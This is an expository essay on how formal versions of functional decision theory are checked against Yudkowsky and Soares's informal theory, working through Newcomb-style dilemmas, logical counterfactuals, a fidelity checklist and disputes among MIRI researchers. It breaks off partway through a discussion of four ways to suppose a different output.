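# How formal versions of functional decision theory are checked against the informal theory

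## Functional decision theory and why it needs a formal version

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the field accepts the expected utility formula but argues about one term in it, which depends on how an agent should picture the world in which it takes a given option, including options it will end up rejecting. The two established answers are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). They agree about ordinary choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, but disagree when someone has predicted the choice in advance or when someone else is reasoning in the same way as the agent.

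Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose whichever output would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* and explained it mostly through stories and worked examples. They also gave an equation, but it requires supposing that a fixed function had returned something other than what it does return, and they did not fully define that operation.

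### Two ways to imagine an act

To compute an expected utility, take an act, list the outcomes it might lead to, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, and add up. The agent then performs the act with the highest total. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation,

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

where $x$ is what the agent has observed, the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, and the hooked arrow stands for "if I did $a$, then $o_j$ would come about". CDT, EDT and FDT are three readings of that arrow.

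Under EDT the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes she has learned that she performed the act, updates all her beliefs on this news, and asks how good the world now looks. Under CDT she supposes instead that something reached in and set her act, and asks what the act would bring about. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantities that the two theories maximize in nearly identical form:

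$$\text{EDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{act},\ \text{observations}\,]$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(\text{act}),\ \text{observations}\,]$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who represents causal knowledge as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Applying the operator means setting the act node to the chosen value, deleting every arrow into it, and then following the arrows out of it to recompute each downstream node in turn. All other nodes stay the same.

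A standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, which appears in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, illustrates the difference between EDT and CDT. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because we keep our knowledge that Kennedy was shot and revise our view of who did it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim. To assess it, we go back to the moment of Oswald's decision, change that decision but nothing earlier, and run events forward. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, and CDT uses the second.

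Newcomb's problem is the classic case where this matters. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Dollars stand in for utility. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She has already left. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-box") or take both ("two-box").

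An EDT agent conditions on each act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that it isn't, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore one-boxes, unless she was already certain that she would two-box, because she cannot condition on an act to which she gives probability zero. A CDT agent intervenes on her act. Her act has no causal effect on the contents of the box, so the probability $p$ that the box is full is the same in both of her hypotheticals. Two-boxing is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever $p$ is, so she takes both boxes. She usually leaves with 1,000, because a good predictor will have foreseen her choice.

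### Two calculators

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. The calculators agree because they are computing the same sum, even though no signal passes between them and their designs may be completely different. A cosmic ray could corrupt one of them, which makes the inference less certain but still reasonable.

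Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. The relation is broader than causation, since the calculators need not affect each other, but it includes causation as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different. The relation is also narrower than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

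FDT replaces causation in CDT with this relation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent, and the model and the agent are like the two calculators. An FDT agent asks what would happen if the function she is now computing returned "one-box", rather than what would happen if her hand reached for one box. In that case the predictor's model almost certainly returned "one-box" too, and the million is in the box. Her expected payoffs are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the EDT agent's, but she gets them by letting the prediction vary with her function, whereas the EDT agent treats every correlation as relevant.

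In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason alike. If both cooperate, they get 1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get 1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and defects, because defection pays 1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. An FDT agent cooperates because the same function determines both her choice and her twin's.

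FDT and EDT agree on those two dilemmas but disagree on the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping death from cancer is worth 1,000,000. An EDT agent's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, so she doesn't smoke. A CDT agent smokes because smoking has no effect on the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion contains no model of her and computes nothing that she computes, so imagining her decision function returning a different output doesn't change whether she gets cancer.

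This is the shakiest of the standard cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit its problems. To get the correlation, they had to let the lesion change what the agent wants and stipulate that she cannot tell which desires she has. They concede that the set-up is also unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Defenders of EDT also offer the "tickle defense", which says that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it. The verdict that EDT refrains therefore applies to the plain version of the theory, without this defense.

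### Choosing without updating

In the remaining two dilemmas, FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. One is Transparent Newcomb, which is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes, since each conditions on what she sees, and 1,001,000 is more than 1,000,000.

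An FDT agent who sees a full box one-boxes. She compares what she would expect to get if her function returned "one-box" on the input "full" with what she would expect if it returned "two-box". If it returned "one-box", the predictor would get this right with probability 0.99 and fill the box, and she would get 1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor would err and leave the box empty, and she would take both boxes and get 1,000. Her expected payoff would be 990,010. If her function returned "two-box", the box would probably be empty, and her expected payoff would be 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore gives up the 1,000 she can see because her comparison includes cases where the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

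Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure with a more sympathetic story. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing 1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she is going to pay him 1,000 on arrival. Once she is in the city, paying brings no further benefit and gives no evidence of one, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. If they can foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as precisely equivalent, and they suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes are responding to the framing.

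| Dilemma | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |

In the last two rows, FDT differs from CDT and EDT in how it treats observations. In the CDT and EDT formulas, the observations are to the right of the conditioning bar, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. An FDT agent keeps these possibilities and uses the observation only to tell which input her function is now processing. A rule that evaluates choices without first conditioning on what the agent has observed is called *updateless*.

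A *policy* is a mapping from every possible observation to an action, for instance "if full, take one box; if empty, take both". An updateless agent can pick one action for the observation in front of her, or she can pick a whole policy and then take the action it prescribes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's published calculations, the agent picks single actions, though they say in a footnote that they prefer policies and that the choice matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. Arbital's formula for FDT ranges over policies.

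FDT thus differs from CDT in being updateless and in using a wider notion of dependence. MacDermott and colleagues showed that these differences matter in different problems. An updateless version of CDT would also one-box in transparent Newcomb, but cooperation between twins requires the wider notion of dependence, because the agent's choice has no physical effect on her twin's.

### Where the theory came from

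FDT developed from two earlier theories, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky had been discussing TDT on the forum LessWrong for some time without publishing it, so Wei Dai wrote up his own synthesis of the forum's ideas in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In Dai's proposal, later named UDT, an algorithm that knows its own source code works out what would logically follow from that code returning one string rather than another. It performs no explicit Bayesian update. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now states the theory in terms of policies, so that the best agent is the one whose policy looks best by its prior beliefs. Yudkowsky gave a full account of TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which extends causal networks to represent the outputs of abstract computations and identifies the decision with one such output. *Cheating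 Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. The whole family is called logical decision theory (LDT), and its members all advise choosing as if controlling the logical output of one's own algorithm.

### A function has only one output

Let $f$ be the agent's decision function and $x$ its input. Since $f$ is deterministic, it returns only one value on $x$. If that value is "one-box", then to evaluate two-boxing the agent has to suppose that $f(x)$ is "two-box", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159. All but one of the options an FDT agent compares are impossible in this way, although she usually doesn't know which ones while deliberating.

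CDT has no comparable difficulty, because an agent could have reached for the other box without violating mathematics. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could, at least in principle, find out what would have followed. One would find agents similar enough to oneself who face the same problem, assign them acts at random in a way no predictor could foresee, and record what they get. The same method can't be used for mathematical facts, because an experimenter can't assign the value of a sum at random.

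Classical logic doesn't help either, because anything follows from a contradiction. If $f(x)$ is not "two-box", an agent that assumes it is can prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. The agent needs a further rule about which facts change along with $f(x)$ and which stay fixed. Claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different are called *logical counterfactuals*.

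Arbital's explanation gives a partial constraint, which is that anyone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should at least imagine it prime everywhere, not prime in some places and composite in others. That is enough to ensure that the twins make the same choice. It doesn't settle whether 7 × 13 still makes 91 in the imagined case, or many similar questions. One that directly affects decisions is how alike two algorithms must be to count as computing the same function. Soares and Levinstein's twin runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and they list a notion of similarity between algorithms among the things a full specification of FDT would need.

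Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant in which the agent imagines running a different function $g$, which does return "two-box", instead of imagining that $f$ has a different output. The variant avoids supposing anything impossible, but it breaks the link between prediction and act. The predictor made her prediction by studying $f$, so if the agent imagines only that $g$ replaces $f$, the prediction still matches $f$. To restore the link, the agent must imagine that predictors of $f$ predict as though $f$ behaved like $g$, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

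They call the lack of a satisfactory account the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and they work around it by assuming that their equation is given a graph of how logical facts depend on one another. They describe constructing such graphs as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Dai had met the same obstacle eight years earlier and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about logical consequences by some unspecified method.

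Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is a fair reason to think that usable heuristics exist, but the analogy is limited. Mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they can treat both answers as possible. The FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's worked example of Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that she will one-box, yet she still has to work out what would have happened if her function had returned "two-box".

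The standard dilemmas hide the problem because their stories specify what depends on what. Readers can see that the twin's choice depends on the agent's and that the cancer does not, so they all draw the same graph. When no story settles the dependencies, we need a method for finding them, and none is established. The post *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to provide one, but it is still concerned with how to define the *do*-operator for logical facts and what a logical causal graph is. Its procedure starts with writing down an intuitive guess at the graph.

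### Whether it is FDT, and whether FDT is right

A *formalization* of functional decision theory (FDT) is a precise rule, in mathematics or code, that takes a described decision problem and returns a choice. It has *fidelity* if it captures what Yudkowsky and Soares meant. Whether an agent ought to choose as they recommend is a separate question about the correctness of FDT itself. People often argue about both at once, but evidence on one can be useless for settling the other.

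In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that one-boxers leave transparent Newcomb with more money, but maintains that the rational choice is still to take both boxes. If he is right, FDT is wrong, but a formalization of FDT that two-boxed would still represent the theory poorly, however sensible its advice. Schwarz could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about that without changing his view of the rational choice.

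*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version of a harsher case called Bomb. An agent sees a live bomb in the left of two transparent boxes. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put it there if and only if he predicted that she would take the right box on seeing it. According to the post, FDT recommends the left box. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject FDT, but a formalization that matches the written theory should also recommend left.

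A formal theory can match FDT's answers without being faithful to it. EDT is a different theory from FDT, but it gives the same verdict in two of the five dilemmas, and the same numbers in Newcomb's problem. *Operationalizing FDT* says a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason". This requirement makes sense for both correctness and fidelity. For correctness, the right reason is whatever makes the choice a good one, while for fidelity it is the reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave, which is that other things in the world depend on the same function.

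The question of whether a formalization matches FDT is hardest to separate from the question of whether FDT is correct when the evidence is about performance. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off, so high payoffs are both their evidence for the theory and part of their description of it. When a formalization does badly in a dilemma where they expect FDT to do well, the formalizer may have misread the theory, or Yudkowsky and Soares may have been mistaken about what it achieves.

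## What the written theory requires of a formalization

Judging whether a formalization is faithful requires a statement of the theory it formalizes. Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their paper on dilemmas and arguments for FDT's answers to them. They define the theory in only a few pages, using a condition stated in words at the end of the third section and an equation in the fifth, both loosened by footnotes.

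### All and only

Yudkowsky and Soares require that when an FDT agent compares two actions, "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her procedure's output must differ between the two scenarios she imagines. They admit that they can't say how to reason about impossible suppositions, and they leave open how she imagines the scenarios as long as she meets this condition.

An agent violates the "all" part if she holds something fixed that depends on her output. The CDT agent does this in Newcomb's problem, where she imagines switching to one box while the prediction stays the same. An agent violates the "only" part if she lets something vary that doesn't depend on her output, as the EDT agent does when she imagines that whether she has cancer varies with her decision to smoke. The "all" part also covers ordinary physical effects, because causation is a special case of subjunctive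 dependence. A formalization that included the effects on copies and predictors but left out the physical effects of the agent's actions would therefore fail too.

But the condition includes no test for dependence. It is clear enough when two calculators compute the same function, but less clear when a predictor computes the same function as the agent, because she may be working from a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if her model is imperfect, the link between prediction and act is weaker but still there. They give no way to measure how much weaker, and in their examples they stipulate that she is right 99% of the time. Two formalizers could therefore accept the condition and still disagree about whether a given predictor depends on the agent.

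### From a world-model to an equation

The fifth section of the paper starts with a procedure common to CDT, EDT and FDT. An agent has a world-model $M$, which might be a full probability distribution or a collection of beliefs and hunches. For each action, she modifies $M$ to get a "hypothetical", a picture of how the world would look if she took that action. She calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest. The theories differ only in what $M$ must contain and how the agent constructs hypotheticals from it.

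Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent uses them to compare options, but neither believes them nor takes them to describe real possible worlds. A formalizer therefore only has to give a rule for constructing the hypotheticals, without showing that there is a possible world in which the agent's function returns something else.

Under FDT, $M$ needs variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, which CDT and EDT do not require. One such variable might stand for 6288 + 1048, and a sensible agent would assign most of her probability to the value 7336. Another stands for the output of FDT itself when run on this agent's model and observations. She varies this variable when she compares her options.

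To vary it, she needs an operator that takes a logical sentence and adjusts her probabilities to represent a scenario in which the sentence is true. Yudkowsky and Soares call this operator *true*. Applied to the negation of the twin prime conjecture, for example, it would give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the conjecture were false. With such an operator they could define FDT in one line:

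$$\mathrm{FDT}^*(P,x) = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{true}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the agent's probability distribution, $x$ is what she has observed, $\mathcal{A}$ is her set of available actions, and $V$ is the utility of the outcome. The argmax is the action that makes the expectation largest. But the paper acknowledges that it has no definition of *true*.

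This gap is separate from the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's research, distinguishes the two in *New paper: "Cheating Death in Damascus"* (2017). A method called logical induction assigns reasonable probabilities to conjectures, but it is unclear how to get from those probabilities to expected utilities in scenarios that contradict themselves. An agent could have excellent probabilities for every open conjecture and still not know what to imagine when she supposes that her own function returned "two-box".

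Yudkowsky and Soares get around the gap by asking for more input. A CDT agent already needs a causal graph. An FDT agent, they propose, can start with a graph $G$ that shows how changing any logical variable would affect all the other variables, physical ones included. Pearl's *do*-operator then takes the place of *true*, and the result is the definition they number (4):

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

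For each action $a$, the agent applies the operator to the node for her function's output and takes the expected value of $V$. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff. If she sets the function's node to "one-box", the act and the prediction change together. The CDT agent's graph has nearly the same shape, with a node for her predisposition in place of the function's node. But the CDT agent sets the node for her act, which deletes the arrow from her predisposition to her act and leaves the prediction unchanged.

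In one sense the equation is a complete procedure, since anyone with $P$, $G$ and $x$ can carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is less well founded than CDT's equation, because Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment and nobody has done the same for $G$. Arbital's defense is that many philosophers also treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident, and that FDT is no more informal than CDT in that case. That seems right, but it only shows that FDT is on a par with the informal version of CDT.

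### A function that refers to itself

"FDT" appears twice in equation (4), with two meanings. On the left it is the action that the procedure actually returns. Inside the *do*-operator it is the name of a variable in the agent's model that represents what the procedure returns. Underlining a symbol means inserting its value into a name. If $x$ is 3, then $Z$ followed by an underlined $x$ names the variable $Z3$. The agent's model therefore contains a variable whose name depends on the model itself, which looks circular.

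Yudkowsky and Soares think this circularity is harmless. An agent can have a variable for her output without knowing its value, just as a student can write $n$ for a sum she hasn't worked out yet. The agent's model can also include itself, since the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that one can build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

The self-reference ensures that the agent varies the output of the function she is running. A formal theory in which she varied her character traits, or which decision theory she subscribes to, would be a different theory, even if it often recommended the same choices. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is at least possible. Perhaps she should, but in equation (4) she supposes instead that the function she is running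 outputs A.

The written theory also requires the agent to identify her own procedure, model and observations precisely enough to pick out the right variable. Formulating a logical decision theory for agents who don't fully know their own algorithm is an open problem, according to Arbital. Yudkowsky and Soares needed such an agent for the smoking lesion problem, where she can't tell whether she has the desires that come with the lesion. Their graph for that case has two function nodes, one for each set of desires, and the lesion determines which node controls her act. A formalization that reproduces this example has to let her set the right node without knowing which one it is, although equation (4) doesn't indicate the need for this.

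### What an observation does

CDT's equation conditions on the observation, "OBS = $x$". In FDT's equation (4), the observation appears only in the name of the node the agent sets, so an agent who observes $y$ instead of $x$ sets a different node.

In transparent Newcomb, the FDT agent's graph has one function node for the input "full" and another for the input "empty". The prediction determines which node determines her act, because it determines what she will see. Suppose she sees that the second box is full. She sets only the "full" node, so the "empty" node keeps the probability $q$ she already gave to taking both boxes if she found the second one empty. When she sets the "full" node to "two-box", the prediction changes in that hypothetical, so the second box is probably empty and the "empty" node probably determines her act.

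One line in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper conflicts with this. Their written-out expectation for transparent Newcomb has an extra "OBS = full" next to the *do*-operator. If the agent conditioned on that, she would compare 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and take both boxes, like the other agents. But their calculation then counts the case in which the box is empty, so the extra term is almost certainly a slip. They make another slip in the original problem, where they give the EDT agent's expected payoff from one-boxing as 999,000, although their own probabilities yield 990,000. A formalization built from the written-out line rather than the numbered equation would get the paper's own example wrong.

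### What the footnotes make optional

Yudkowsky and Soares's preference for policies over single actions can matter when several agents are involved, as a small coordination game shows. Put two copies of an agent in a red room and a blue room, and pay them only if one presses A and the other presses B. The copy in the red room can set the function's output for "red", but she has to treat the output for "blue" as something she merely has beliefs about. If she thinks A and B equally likely there, both of her buttons look equally good. Her copy is in the same position, and if they break ties in the same way they will press the same button. An agent who chooses policies can select "A in red, B in blue" in one go. By the authors' own preference, then, a formalization that ranges over policies is closer to FDT than equation (4) is. Arbital's formula is of this kind:

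$$Q(s) = \Big(\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_i U(o_i)\, P(\ulcorner Q = \pi \urcorner \triangleright o_i)\Big)(s)$$

The agent's algorithm $Q$ finds the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected utility and applies it to her sense data $s$. The triangle stands for the missing operator, and the corner marks turn "$Q$ outputs $\pi$" into a statement the agent can reason about.

Graphs are optional as well. Yudkowsky and Soares use them because they are simple, formal and easy to picture, and they mention that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse the equations. They say they rely only on the independence relations that the graphs encode, so any formalization of CDT that respects those relations will agree with them. The same reasoning should apply to FDT, provided that the formalization agrees with their graphs about what stays fixed when the agent varies her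 output, which is the "all and only" condition again. Agreement about statistical independence isn't enough, because a graph with an arrow from A to B and one with an arrow from B to A encode the same statistical facts, yet setting A changes B only in the first.

A formalization can even do without the *do*-operator. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an "evidential version of FDT", in which the agent conditions on the logical fact that her function returns $a$. They set it aside because nobody had defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences. This is hard to reconcile with their main text, where they write that functional decision theorists insist that conditionals are not counterfactuals. The most charitable reading of the two passages is that conditioning is allowed if it changes all and only the right things. Conditioning on a logical fact does make the twin's choice vary with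 the agent's own. Whether it also leaves the smoking lesion unchanged depends on her probabilities. If she thinks that functions that return "smoke" tend to belong to people with lesions, conditioning on that output will raise her probability of having one, and the formalization will have changed something it should not.

The equations also imply that FDT, CDT and EDT recommend the same act whenever everything correlated with the agent's act is an effect of it. This is easy to check in ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. A formalization that gives the wrong recommendation in these cases is wrong, even if it handles problems with predictors correctly.

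| What a formalization should do | Standing | Where Yudkowsky and Soares support it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by expected utility | Required | Section 5, the general formula |
| Vary the output of the agent's own function, rather than her bodily act or her choice of function | Required | Section 3, where they reject the variant with a different function; equation (4) |
| Vary everything that subjunctively depends on that output | Required | Section 3, "all" |
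| Vary nothing else | Required | Section 3, "only" |
| Use the observation to select the function's input, without conditioning on it | Required | Section 5, comparison of equations (3) and (4) |
| Let the agent represent her own procedure before she knows its output | Required by equation (4) | Section 5, on self-reference |
| Agree with CDT and EDT when every correlation with the act is an effect of the act | Follows from the equations | End of section 5 |
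| Choose policies instead of single actions | Preferred | Footnotes 7 and 16 |
| Use graphs | Optional | Footnote 8 |
| Use the *do*-operator | Optional | Footnote 9 |
| Say where the dependence structure comes from | Open | Section 5, after equation (4) |

The list is useful for ruling theories out. CDT fails the "all" requirement, plain EDT fails the "only" requirement, and both also fail because they condition on the observation. The list is much less useful for picking out a single theory, because two formalizations can satisfy every required item and still give different answers when each specifies differently what depends on what.

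### One theory or several

So far the checklist has treated FDT as a single theory, but some people who worked with its developers don't think of it that way. In a conversation that Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told several MIRI researchers that he had been reading FDT as an updateless version of CDT. They thought his reading was too narrow, but disagreed about how much broader it should be.

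Abram Demski replied that FDT was supposed to be an overarching framework for decision theories "in the MIRI style", and that it may or may not be updateless. On another occasion he called it an umbrella term, left vague partly by design to get the main points across without too many commitments. Bensinger agreed that FDT was a framework, but as he understood it, FDT was meant to require agents to identify with their algorithm and to be updateless, while leaving open whether they should evaluate options by counterfactuals or by conditioning. He thought the paper left this last point unclear because a version with counterfactuals was easier to explain to philosophers. Scott Garrabrant pictured a cube whose three axes were algorithm or physical object, CDT or EDT, and updateless or not. In his view FDT was mostly about the first axis, and the paper might or might not specify the others.

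Their disagreement over updating can change the verdict on a formalization. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for some money. If it lands heads, he gives her a much larger sum, provided he predicts she would have paid on tails. An updateless agent who sees tails pays, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the toss. An agent who conditions on tails sees only a loss and refuses. Timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT's predecessor, also refuses, and Demski described an updating version of FDT as basically TDT. A formalization that refuses to pay might therefore still count as a version of FDT in Demski's usage, but it couldn't in Bensinger's. The historical record favors Bensinger's usage, since MIRI said in 2017 that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

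Wei Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory (UDT), disagreed with FDT's use of counterfactuals instead of conditioning. In a message that Bensinger passed on in the same exchange, Soares recalled that Dai did not endorse FDT's focus on reasoning with causal-style graphs and wanted an approach in which the agent conditions on logical facts she is uncertain about. Soares believed this was one reason Dai had declined to be a co-author. He said he had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to include Dai's approach, though he admitted that this was not the paper's emphasis. He was speaking from memory, but the footnote about an evidential version fits his account well.

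Sources disagree about how FDT and UDT are related. MIRI called FDT a generalization of UDT, which would make UDT a special case, but Dai calls FDT MIRI's "variant of UDT" in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). In the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), one participant mentions preferring UDT to FDT, which would make little sense if the names were interchangeable. Dai also suggests that MIRI was perhaps wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. He soon had second thoughts about blaming MIRI, because he didn't remember objecting when it sent him drafts. His list of unsolved problems includes how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether the definitions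 would lead to reasonable decisions. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track at all.

Disputes like this also arise about CDT. Gallow writes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of CDT relied on counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, and that philosophers still disagree about what role each was meant to play. CDT has been a productive theory anyway, though its critics and defenders have to say which version they mean.

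### Which standard to use

The reasons for going by the text are mostly practical. Anyone can read it, and it doesn't change when its authors change their minds. The recollections date from years later, and some come from colleagues rather than from Yudkowsky or Soares. But the text contains slips and doesn't specify the operator that formalizers most need to define. MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"* also presented it as an introduction, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the version they prefer, the policy version, in a footnote. A strict reader of equation (4) would have to give that version a lower score.

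If fidelity means capturing what Yudkowsky and Soares meant, their intentions matter, and they are most useful where the text supports two readings. The main text alone suggests that a formalization based on conditioning is a rival to FDT, but Soares's message makes it much more likely that the footnote was serious and that such a formalization can qualify as a version of FDT. Intentions can't settle every question, because nobody can recover what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by *true* in a case they never considered, and they may not have meant anything definite.

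A formalization could also be judged by whether it keeps the idea shared by the whole family of theories, that agents control the output of their algorithm and not just a single bodily act. Demski regarded this idea as the one part that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the matter accepted. A formalization that keeps it may be worth having, whether or not it is called FDT. But this test is too weak to establish fidelity to FDT, because an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging and an agent who refuses can both be described as choosing the output of their algorithm.

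The three standards give the same result for much of the checklist. A formalization in which the agent varies only her physical act fails all three: the text, the authors' intentions and the shared core. One that conditions on observations fails by the text and by Bensinger's account of the intentions, but Demski would accept it. None of the three rules out a formalization merely for replacing graph surgery with conditioning on logical facts, though its proponents still have to show that it holds the lesion fixed.

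## Checking the answers on standard dilemmas

The most common way to check a formalization is to try it on a dilemma for which FDT's answer has already been published. The formalizer encodes the dilemma in the form her rule requires, usually a graph with probabilities and payoffs. She then works out which act the rule recommends and compares it with the one Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. If the two differ, she can revise the rule, redraw the graph, or conclude that she misread FDT.

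Matching FDT's answer on a single dilemma is very weak evidence that a formal version is correct. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT and EDT both assign $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing, once an error in the paper's EDT figure is corrected. A formalization that mistakenly described EDT would therefore give the same values as FDT.

A researcher can learn more about a formal rule by varying the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right with probability $r$, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,r$ on average and two-boxing is worth $1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,r$. The two are equal at $r = 0.5005$, so a faithful rule should switch to two-boxing when the accuracy drops below 50.05%. A rule that one-boxes whenever there is a predictor would give the right answer at 99% accuracy but the wrong answer at 50.01%.

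The published answers need checking too. In a dilemma called mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because if the agent's decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would predict this and not run the program. If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs an average of $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance of that error, while paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent should pay once the chance exceeds 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that the agent refuses at 0.09%, but they also say that the agent pays at 0.011%, where refusing would cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%. A formalization that refuses at 0.011% therefore follows the theory even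 though it contradicts the printed answer.

### Four ways to suppose a different output

*Operationalizing FDT* uses test dilemmas both to build its rule and to check it. Its main case is Parfit's hitchhiker with simpler payoffs, where rescue is worth 1,000 and paying the driver costs 1. The agent is already in town. In the logical causal graph, she sets the node "Does my algorithm pay?". The node "I am in town" is downstream of it because the driver's prediction depends on her algorithm.

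This raises a question that doesn't come up for CDT. One can describe Pearl's *do*-operator in two ways:

- Cut the arrows into the action node, then condition on the action.
- Cut the arrows into the action node, forget the values of everything downstream of it, then condition on the action.

The two descriptions agree for physical causes, because everything downstream of an action is in the future, so the agent hasn't observed it and has nothing to forget. But the hitchhiker has observed something downstream of her algorithm's output, so the formalizer must decide whether her operator erases that observation.

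Anyone formalizing the theory must also decide whether to cut the incoming arrows, which makes four possible operators. Cut-and-forget takes both steps, cut-only and forget-only take one each, and plain conditioning, which is evidential decision theory (EDT), takes neither.

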